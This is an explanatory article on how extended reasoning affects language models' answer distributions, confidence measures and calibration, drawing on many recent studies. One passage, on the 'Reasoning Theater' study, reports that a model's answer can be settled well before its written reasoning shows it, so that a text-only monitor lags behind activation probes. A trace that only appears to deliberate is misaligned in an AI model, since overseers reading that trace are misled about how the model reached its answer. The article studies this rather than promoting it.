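# How extended reasoning changes language models' answer distributions and confidence

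## What do "answer distribution" and "confidence" mean for a model that reasons first?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to tens of thousands of words, and it usually makes answers to hard math and coding problems more accurate. It also changes two things that accuracy scores don't measure: how the model's answers are distributed when it is asked the same question many times, and how confident it appears in each answer.

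A model's confidence can mean the figure it writes down or the probability it gives to the words of its answer. When the model reasons first, these are different quantities, and neither is the spread of its answers over repeated runs. Two papers that seem to disagree about confidence can therefore both be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that the confidence figures reasoning models write down match their accuracy better than those of ordinary models do. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that reasoning made models overconfident on questions about images, as measured by the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers. The distinction matters more for moral questions, which have no answer key to show which figure to trust.

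### From next tokens to answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

The software running a model chooses each token using the model's probabilities, and the method it uses is a setting separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same output every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature, T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values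 shift probability towards the more likely tokens. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, followed the developers' recommendations and ran one model at 1.0 and two others at 0.6. At 0.6, a 60/40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 66/34. Small shifts like this can add up, because the adjustment applies to every token of a long trace as well as to the answer. How widely a model's answers spread therefore depends on the temperature.

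A model can be prompted or trained to write a trace. Prompting is the older method. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, and the model imitated them. When asked how many cars are in a car park after two join three, it wrote out the addition before answering 5. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A trained reasoning model writes its trace unprompted because its developers changed its weights, usually by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

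Welch and colleagues ran one model with and without an instruction to reason, then compared it with a sibling model that its developers had trained to reason. Any difference in confidence between the two prompts comes from the text before the answer, but a difference between the two models could also come from training.

The output is divided the same way in both cases. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) treat everything up to the marker that closes the reasoning as the trace and everything after it as the answer. They point out that this split is only a parsing convention, since the model assigns probability to a single string containing both.

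A model's answer distribution for a question gives the probability of each possible final answer, taken over all the reasoning traces the model might write. This requires deciding which strings count as the same answer, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They extracted the final result from short answers to mathematics problems and used a second language model to group most other responses. Grouping is harmless for numerical answers, but for open-ended questions it can affect the measured distribution, since coarse groups make a model look more settled than fine ones do.

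### Three measures of confidence

Write x for the question, r for one particular trace and a for the answer that follows it.

*Answer-token probability* is P(a | r, x), the probability the model gives its answer after the prompt and its own reasoning. Measuring it takes only one run but requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of their probabilities, so it shrinks as answers get longer, and Welch and colleagues also computed versions that correct for length.

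*Sampling frequency* is the share of independent runs that end in a given answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but it can be slow and expensive because each run generates a new reasoning trace. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per trace. A precise estimate also requires many runs. If the true share is 0.6, an estimate from 10 runs has a standard error of about 0.15, and one from 50 runs about 0.07.

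The idea began as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question and kept the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that run, corrected for length, added little useful information beyond how often the runs agreed. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model had given very similar probabilities to right and wrong runs.

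*Stated confidence* is the figure the model reports when asked, as in "Confidence: 85%". Measuring it requires only one run and access to the text. But the model generates this figure as text, and nothing in next-token prediction forces it to agree with the other two measures. Some researchers use a hybrid. Welch and colleagues, for example, asked the model whether its answer was correct, then divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call this self-reported confidence, though it also requires token probabilities.

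The meaning of a confidence estimate also depends on whether the model gives it before or after reasoning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that before reasoning, a model can at best estimate how often it would solve the problem over many attempts, whereas afterwards it can assess a particular piece of working and a particular answer. They trained models to report both estimates, scoring the early one against the success rate over a group of runs and the late one against whether that one answer was right. A late estimate well above the early one is not in itself a sign of error, since the working may be good.

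### How researchers score confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of correct answers. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. ECE sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

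A model can get a perfect ECE of zero by assigning its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, even though this doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, most often with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

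The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Here are three ways it might attach confidence to them:

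| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.50 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 on the 70 right answers, 0.85 on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The confidence scores in the top row are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding mistakes. Those in the bottom row are badly overconfident, yet discarding every answer with confidence below 0.9 would remove all the errors and no correct answers. The two rows have nearly equal Brier scores, so a Brier score alone would not show which fault a model had.

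When confidence only weakly ranks correct answers above wrong ones, using it to filter out errors also discards many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Using that confidence to cut the error rate to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers.

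Researchers have defensible reasons for choosing different scores when they study reasoning. Del and colleagues used AUROC because the percentages models state are often poorly scaled, and because agreement over a few runs can take only a few values. With two runs, for example, the most common answer can only have a share of 0.5 or 1. Nakkiran and colleagues used a calibration error and scored the most common answer over 50 runs, whereas Finlay and colleagues scored each answer separately. If reasoning raises all of a model's confidence figures without changing their order, calibration gets worse but AUROC stays the same.

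All of these scores need an answer key. Entropy can be computed without one, so it is the main measure for questions with no agreed answer.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For answers with probabilities p(a),

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a).$$

Entropy, H, is measured in bits. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain answer has 0 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of answers, which is often easier to picture.

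Now let R stand for the trace, which varies from run to run. The probability of an answer is an average over traces, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid r, x).$$

This is the law of total probability. Arzhantsev and colleagues conclude from it that a single run, which shows only one trace, does not reveal how much support an answer has across the others. The answer-token probability from that run is one P(A | r, x) on the right-hand side, while sampling frequency estimates the left-hand side, P(A | x).

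Uncertainty splits in the same way. Let H(A | R, x) be the entropy that remains once the trace is on the page, averaged over traces. Then

$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid R, x) + I(A;R \mid x).$$

The last term is the mutual information between answer and trace: how much someone would learn about the answer by finding out which trace the model had written. To see where it comes from, subtract H(A | R, x) from H(A | x) and use the averaging formula to replace P(A | x) where it stands outside the logarithm. What remains is

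$$I(A;R \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \sum_a P(a \mid r, x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid r, x)}{P(a \mid x)}.$$

For each trace, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far that trace's answer distribution is from the overall one. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So the mutual information is zero only when every trace leads to the same distribution.

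The uncertainty left after a trace therefore cannot, on average, exceed the uncertainty over runs, although a particular trace can leave more doubt than there was overall, for instance by turning up a good objection. When a study reports that a model is more confident after one trace than the spread of its answers across repeated runs would suggest, part of that result follows from this mathematical limit, so the study needs to measure the size of the gap.

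The uncertainty across runs can be much larger than the uncertainty left at the end of each trace. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that 6 traces in 10 end with a probability of 0.98 on A, while the other 4 end with 0.02 on A and 0.98 on B. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. The entropy over runs is 0.97 bits, almost that of a fair coin. Yet every run looks decided, because each trace ends with only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. The other 0.83 bits come from which trace the model samples.

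Now suppose that 19 traces in 20 end with 0.98 on A. The overall probability of A is then about 0.93, and the entropy over runs is 0.36 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely answers, compared with nearly 2 for the 60/40 split. The distribution over runs has narrowed, but the entropy at the end of each trace is still 0.14 bits. Someone who runs the model once and reads the answer-token probability will almost always see 0.98 in both cases.

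Taking more samples does not help if the analysis scores each one in isolation. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, for example, draws several outputs and averages the negative log-probability that the model gave to each. Welch and colleagues note that this does not measure disagreement, because the score will be low if each output was individually likely, even when the outputs contradict one another. If the probabilities come from the answer words after each run's own trace, the method estimates H(A | R, x) and would return about 0.14 bits for both the divided model and the settled one.

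A model's uncertainty can fall along every trace without the right answer becoming more probable on average. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*. A model starts by giving a right and a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 each. Its first reasoning step moves the probability of the right answer to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits in both cases, but the average probability of the right answer is still 0.5.

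The same is true in general, which limits what "narrowing" can mean. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow the answer distribution as a trace grows. They stop the trace at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and record the answers it reaches. Along any one trace, the distribution can shift sharply towards a single answer. But averaged over all the ways the trace could have gone up to that point, it equals the distribution the model had before writing anything, because that distribution was already the average over all its traces. Reasoning therefore cannot narrow its own answer distribution, only produce one that is narrower than some other distribution, which a study has to specify.

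### Compared with what?

Researchers usually compare answers given after reasoning with direct answers, which they get by telling the model to reply at once or by switching its reasoning off. This gives the model a different text to continue, so the resulting distribution need not equal the average over reasoning traces, and on a long calculation it would be surprising if it did. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through it. The safe approach is to treat one-word answers, full-sentence answers and chain of thought as separate configurations, each with its own samples, as they did.

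Many comparisons are less complete. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied models that grade other models' responses, and found that the probabilities over possible scores were more concentrated after a trace than without one. But they used a single greedy trace per item, so they were comparing the direct-answer distribution with P(A | r, x) for one r. The 60/40 model above would also look sharpened on that test. It would take repeated runs to determine whether the answers also agreed more from run to run.

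With enough runs in both modes, there are four changes to look for:

- **Narrowing.** The answers bunch together over repeated runs. A model that gives A 60% of the time when it answers directly gives it 93% of the time after reasoning, and entropy falls from 0.97 bits to about 0.36.
- **Widening.** The same change in reverse. This can be an improvement, if the direct answer was a confident guess or the question really is open.
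- **A shift of the favoured answer.** A 60/40 split in favour of A becomes 60/40 in favour of B. Entropy is 0.97 bits both times, so a study that reports only entropy will miss the change entirely.
- **Instability.** The leading answer will not stay put. It changes as the trace gets longer, or when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. To track this within a trace, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count how often the lead changes hands and how often an earlier leader comes back.

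A model's answer distribution can narrow and shift at the same time, as when it goes from 60% on A to 95% on B. If A was the right answer, the fall in entropy reflects high confidence in a wrong answer.

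## Why is the final answer almost certain once the reasoning is written?

A reasoning trace usually reaches a conclusion before the model gives its answer. The model then only has to repeat that conclusion, and repetition is easy to predict, so the answer gets a probability close to one whether or not it is right. Welch and colleagues call this *implicit answer conditioning*, because the model conditions on an answer that the trace already contains or implies. After reasoning, answer-token probability therefore measures how well the answer fits the trace.

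### How a trace fixes the answer

Welch and colleagues describe a question about an image, where the right answer is 2 inches. The model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning trace neared that answer, the model's probability for 3 inches rose sharply, and it ended higher than when the model answered directly.

The extra confidence can come from a value the model sampled earlier in its reasoning, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the trace begins by describing the image, and when it has to name a length, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.55 and "2" a probability of 0.45. The software happens to sample "3". The next few sentences use that figure, and the last one concludes that the length is 3 inches. When the model finally answers, it gives "3" a probability of 0.99, because a text that has just concluded 3 hardly ever goes on to answer 2.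 If the software had sampled "2" instead, the model would have ended up equally sure of 2.

A probability of 0.99 is sensible as a prediction about text. The model was uncertain at a single token early in the trace, and a score computed from the answer tokens leaves that token out. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between language models, therefore warns against treating an answer's probability after a trace as a measure of uncertainty before reasoning.

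Because probabilities cannot go above one, a large rise in confidence can shrink the gaps between answers and make their ranking less reliable. A model might give its direct answers a probability of 0.9 when it knows the subject and 0.5 when it is guessing. After reasoning, both could be above 0.99, and any remaining difference could come from incidental details such as phrasing.

Welch and colleagues write the change in confidence as Δs = s(ŷ | x, r) − s(ŷ | x), where s is the confidence score for the predicted answer ŷ, x is the question and r is the reasoning trace. They propose that Δs is positive on average, and about as large when the predicted answer is wrong as when it is right. They checked this by tracking one model's confidence in its eventual answer as it reasoned through visual mathematics problems. Confidence rose in nearly the same way for right and wrong answers.

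### Tests on questions about images

The main experiment used four vision-language models, which take images as well as text: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B, and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model answered with and without a prompt to reason. The sibling model trained to reason was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

Welch and colleagues took questions from four datasets. OK-VQA contains picture questions that require outside knowledge, MathVista visual math problems, and MMMU-Pro-Vision expert-level questions. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which involves classifying images of cats and dogs, served as a control because reasoning barely improves accuracy on it. For confidence measures that required repeated runs, the researchers sampled 10 outputs per question.

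They scored each measure with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how fast the error rate among the remaining answers falls as answers are discarded, starting with the least confident. PRR divides the improvement over random discarding by the improvement a perfect ordering would give. A perfect ordering therefore scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. Unlike many such metrics, PRR depends little on the model's overall accuracy.

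These are the PRR scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, where "agreement" is the share of the 10 runs that gave the most common answer:

| Dataset | Answer-token probability: direct | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason | Agreement: direct | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
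| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 63.6% for direct answers to 70.4% with the reasoning prompt and 80.3% for the trained model, but answer-token probabilities became less useful for identifying wrong answers. For the trained model, they ranked correct answers above wrong ones hardly more often than chance.

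The other models followed the same pattern. The PRR of answer-token probability fell in all 20 comparisons across models and datasets. Its calibration usually got worse too, with expected calibration error rising in 13 of the 16 comparisons that used a prompt.

Agreement did much better on the three question-answering datasets, where its PRR rose in all 15 comparisons, but its PRR fell in all five comparisons on the pet images. It may have fallen there because repeated runs only help when they make different mistakes. If all 10 runs misread a cat's markings in the same way, they will agree on the wrong breed.

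The number of samples does not explain agreement's advantage. Welch and colleagues also computed Monte Carlo sequence entropy from the same 10 outputs, and this score does not measure whether the answers match. On MathVista, its PRR fell from 0.440 to 0.279 when the model reasoned, while agreement's PRR nearly doubled.

Welch and colleagues argue that the length of the traces doesn't inflate confidence, because they found lower confidence with longer traces, even after controlling for whether the answer was correct. This rules out a simple account in which more words mean more confidence, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a model wrote more on the same question, since harder questions tend to produce both longer traces and more doubt.

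Confidence was higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. This correlation could also arise if easy questions led the model to repeat itself, so the researchers edited the traces. They took 3,900 OK-VQA traces that contained the predicted answer, replaced every exact occurrence of it with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. Accuracy could not change, because the answer was fixed. The PRR of answer-token probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

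Masking the answer helped much less on MathVista, where it raised PRR from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for direct answers. That closed about a fifth of the gap, whereas masking closed more than nine-tenths of it on OK-VQA. Random masking made the ranking slightly worse than chance. The smaller gain on MathVista may be because a calculation can determine a number without stating it. Deleting "12" from a trace does little when "3 × 4" is still there. But the experiment didn't isolate this effect, so the evidence that explicit mentions of the answer matter is stronger than the evidence that implied ones do.

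The most extreme case came from asking a model to answer repeatedly. On 200 MathVista problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned and answered, then did so again several times with all its earlier traces and answers still in view. In the first round, the log-probability of its answers was clearly below zero. After just that one round, it was close to zero, meaning a probability close to one. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing tendency to repeat itself, not to any gain in accuracy. A user who asks a model to "check again" in the same conversation will therefore see token probabilities close to one, even though the second check adds little reason to trust the answer.

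### Uncertainty inside the trace

If the model's uncertainty lies at forks in the reasoning trace, the trace tokens should retain information about it that the answer tokens lose. Singal (2026) tested this in *When Thinking Hurts* with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, measuring how well entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, the entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.899. For the Thinking version it was 0.492, about chance. The average entropy of the tokens in the Thinking model's trace had an AUROC of 0.647, which is much lower than for the direct answers but still informative.

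The Thinking model gave only 34 wrong "yes" answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but 0.4 is much too large to be explained by the small sample alone. The Thinking model also failed to give a clear answer to 22% of the questions, while the Instruct model always gave one. Some of the hardest questions may therefore be missing from the Thinking model's score, leaving fewer visibly uncertain answers for answer entropy to detect. Differences in the two models' training may also explain part of the drop.

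The collapse does not happen in every model. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another vision model that reasons before answering, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.716 and trace entropy 0.759. A third model, InternVL3-8B, wrote a trace for only half the questions, and on those the two measures were nearly equal. Singal concludes that the collapse depends on how developers train a model. All the runs used greedy decoding, so the study does not show whether answer entropy would recover under sampling.

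Evidence from text models gives some support for measuring uncertainty within the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that how uncertainty changes along a trace strongly predicts whether the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem is correct. But that signal may partly reflect trace length. For the Qwen model on the photograph questions, trace length alone had an AUROC of 0.710, higher than that of entropy. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) likewise reports that a length effect in how researchers score traces can be mistaken for a signal about correctness.

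### Models as judges

Losing the spread of probability across answer tokens is a practical problem when that spread is useful. Developers often use one language model to grade the responses of others, and a grader that splits its probability between 6 and 7 gives them more information than one that only outputs 7.

In a 2025 study of these graders, Wang and colleagues asked four text models to score responses from 1 to 9, with or without writing a brief explanation first. They then compared using the mode, which is the most probable score, with using the mean, which weights every score by its probability. The mean can separate two responses that both have a mode of 7.

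Explaining before scoring narrowed the score distribution in every setting where its spread was measured. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored responses one at a time on a benchmark called RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original nine-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the rescaled figure fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

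Graders were often worse at picking the response that people preferred when their scores were narrower. With the mean as the score, graders that answered directly were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B got 79.3% right on RewardBench without an explanation and 72.7% with one. With the mode as the score, its accuracy fell less, from 72.2% to 69.6%, as one would expect if part of the harm came from losing the spread. For GPT-4o the drop was small, from 88.0% without an explanation to 87.4% with one.

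Reasoning did help when graders had to say which of two responses was better, without scoring either. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for grading, reached 75.4% on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, when it reasoned first and only 33.4% when it didn't. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on both benchmarks. GPT-4o gained slightly on MT-Bench but did better without reasoning on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find comparing two responses hard enough that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution. So a narrower distribution can come with better or worse judgments, depending on how much the model needed to reason.

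A model that reasons before judging an answer both writes an argument and reads it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studies the effect of reading alone, using judges that give verdicts without reasoning of their own. One model answered questions, and other models judged whether each answer was correct, with or without seeing the first model's reasoning trace.

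Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. Another copy of the model accepted about half of the wrong answers when the reasoning trace was hidden, and about 86% of them when it could see the trace. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, so reading an argument for an answer made this weak judge more likely to endorse it.

Whose reasoning it was didn't seem to matter much. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and was given the same kind of reasoning trace. With the trace hidden, it accepted 53.7%.

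Stronger judges often used the trace to find mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted about 29% of the wrong answers when it could not see the trace and 8% when it could. But seeing the trace also made it reject more of the right answers, about 44% instead of 9%. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers than it did without them.

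Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This made almost every judge less willing to accept the answer. Since the statements did not contradict anything in the trace, the judges must have been responding partly to how smoothly it read. The experiment shows that a fluent trace can change a model's judgment even when the model did not write any of it. It doesn't directly test implicit answer conditioning, because the researchers measured verdicts and not the probability of an answer.

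### Does the same happen in large text models?

Welch and colleagues argue that vision makes the problem worse. The trace can describe an image in definite words even though the image is still ambiguous, and the model can then draw its conclusion from the description. With a written question, the evidence is already text, so this gap doesn't arise. Their models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Both are reasons to expect a weaker effect in large text models.

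*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability when they reasoned first, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely improved accuracy and often lowered it, but the models still became significantly more confident in their wrong answers.

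Reasoning made calibration worse for the five smaller models and slightly better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Expected calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that its accuracy could not change. On those questions calibration got worse for all seven models, with GPT-4o's error rising from 0.07 to 0.09. GPT-4o had become overconfident too, but only slightly, and across all questions its gains in accuracy outweighed this.

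Reasoning also worsens ranking less in text models than in the Qwen vision models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, reasoning cut the entropy over its answer options by 87%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell only from 0.72 to 0.64. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and both models stayed well above chance. In the paper's wider tests of ways to detect false answers, reasoning weakened methods that compare repeated outputs less than methods that rely on a model's internal signals.

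DeepSeek-R1, a large text-only reasoning model, shows a similar convergence. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) gave it competition mathematics problems, added a sentence to each trace telling the model to conclude, and sampled eight continuations. By the end of the trace, the entropy of those answers was low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The much smaller Qwen3-8B behaved almost the same way, so at least in this test, model size made little difference to the entropy at the end of a wrong trace.

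The best evidence against a complete collapse of the answer distribution also comes from mathematics. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three families of text models on five benchmarks. They added a short cue to each finished trace asking for the final answer, and had the model answer again without further reasoning. If the trace fully fixed the answer, the two answers should match. They matched for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones.

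This finding and the DeepSeek-R1 result can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Feng and colleagues measured whether several answers drawn from one trace agreed with each other, while Yu and colleagues checked whether a new answer agreed with the original. They also used different models and problems. Still, the low match rate in Yu and colleagues' study is hard to reconcile with the idea that every wrong trace commits the model firmly to the answer it gave. Many of the wrong traces in their study seem to have supported their answers only weakly, and generating another answer from the same trace was a way to find them with little extra compute.

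None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and outsiders cannot repeat them on models whose developers hide token probabilities. In the text models that researchers have tested, the answer token's probability after reasoning is inflated but can still be informative, to a degree that varies with the model and the task.

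## When during the reasoning does the answer settle?

A model's answer is usually close to fixed by the end of its reasoning trace, but it may have settled long before. If it settles a third of the way through, the rest of the trace can read like deliberation without changing the result. To find out when the answer settles, researchers have to measure it partway through the trace.

### Measuring an answer before the model gives it

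The method that needs the least compute is forced answering. Researchers cut the trace off at some point, add a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and see what the model writes next. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. But the cue is an intervention, since the model might otherwise have kept reasoning. Cutting the trace off in the middle of a calculation can also lead the model to give an intermediate result as its answer.

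Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used resampling, in which the model completes a partial reasoning trace many times. This estimates the distribution of final answers from that point, but it takes a lot of compute. It can also make an answer look settled before the model has worked it out. If a model always gets long multiplication right when it writes out the steps, completions sampled before the first step will all agree, even if the model could not state the product immediately.

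Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the eventual answer from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Probing doesn't interrupt the reasoning trace. But a successful probe only shows that the activations contain information about the answer, and the model may not use that information.

A probe can also pick up the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and one to predict the final answer. They compared the probes at points just before the model named an option it would not end up choosing. On synthetic logic puzzles, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, barely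 above the 18.6% expected by chance. When the next option mentioned is also the final answer, a probe could score well just by predicting that mention.

Han and colleagues found the reverse order when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The final answer was much easier to predict with a probe than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the right answer only 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the right one. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal.

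### Uncertainty from step to step

*Think or Not?* (2025) applied forced answering to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. After each paragraph of the trace, the researchers added an answer prompt and computed the entropy of the model's probabilities over the candidate answers.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, entropy was already lower on questions it went on to answer correctly than on those it got wrong. The difference was clearest on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. The paper describes this as an initial intuition about the right answer, but it could also mean that some questions were simply easy for the model.

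Entropy dropped early in the reasoning on CommonsenseQA and more gradually on MMLU-Pro. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, it rose before it fell, so the first steps of reasoning made the model less sure. Stopping each trace once entropy was low enough cut the number of tokens by 50.8% across six benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by 1.1%.

These curves are averages, so they can look smooth even if individual traces change suddenly. If uncertainty dropped all at once in every trace, but at a different point in each, the average would still fall gradually.

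### The commitment boundary

Looking at traces one by one, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the change is usually sudden. They cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer. Write p_i for the probability of the model's preferred answer after i sentences, measured on the first token of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises it most:

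$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The definition finds a largest rise in every trace, even if confidence climbs gradually, so the evidence for a sharp boundary is the size of that rise. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked through the competition problems in MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its final level.

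Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on four datasets: MATH-500, harder competition mathematics from AIME 2025, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after only 13–23% of the reasoning trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. They conclude that when the answer settles depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task.

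*Reasoning Theater* by Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and found that when the answer settled depended on the question's difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, probes of the models' activations could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor that saw only the text. On harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer depended more on the reasoning. Stopping when a probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

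To check whether text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave its original answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The second test slightly favours keeping the original answer, because the model still had the earlier working intact. Altering half the later numbers still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so text after the boundary can affect the answer. Later text probably leaves the answer unchanged in normal traces because the two agree.

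Scalena and colleagues dropped problems the model could solve without reasoning, and kept only traces that raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.5. The boundary therefore describes reasoning that worked, and provides little evidence about how a model settles on a wrong answer.

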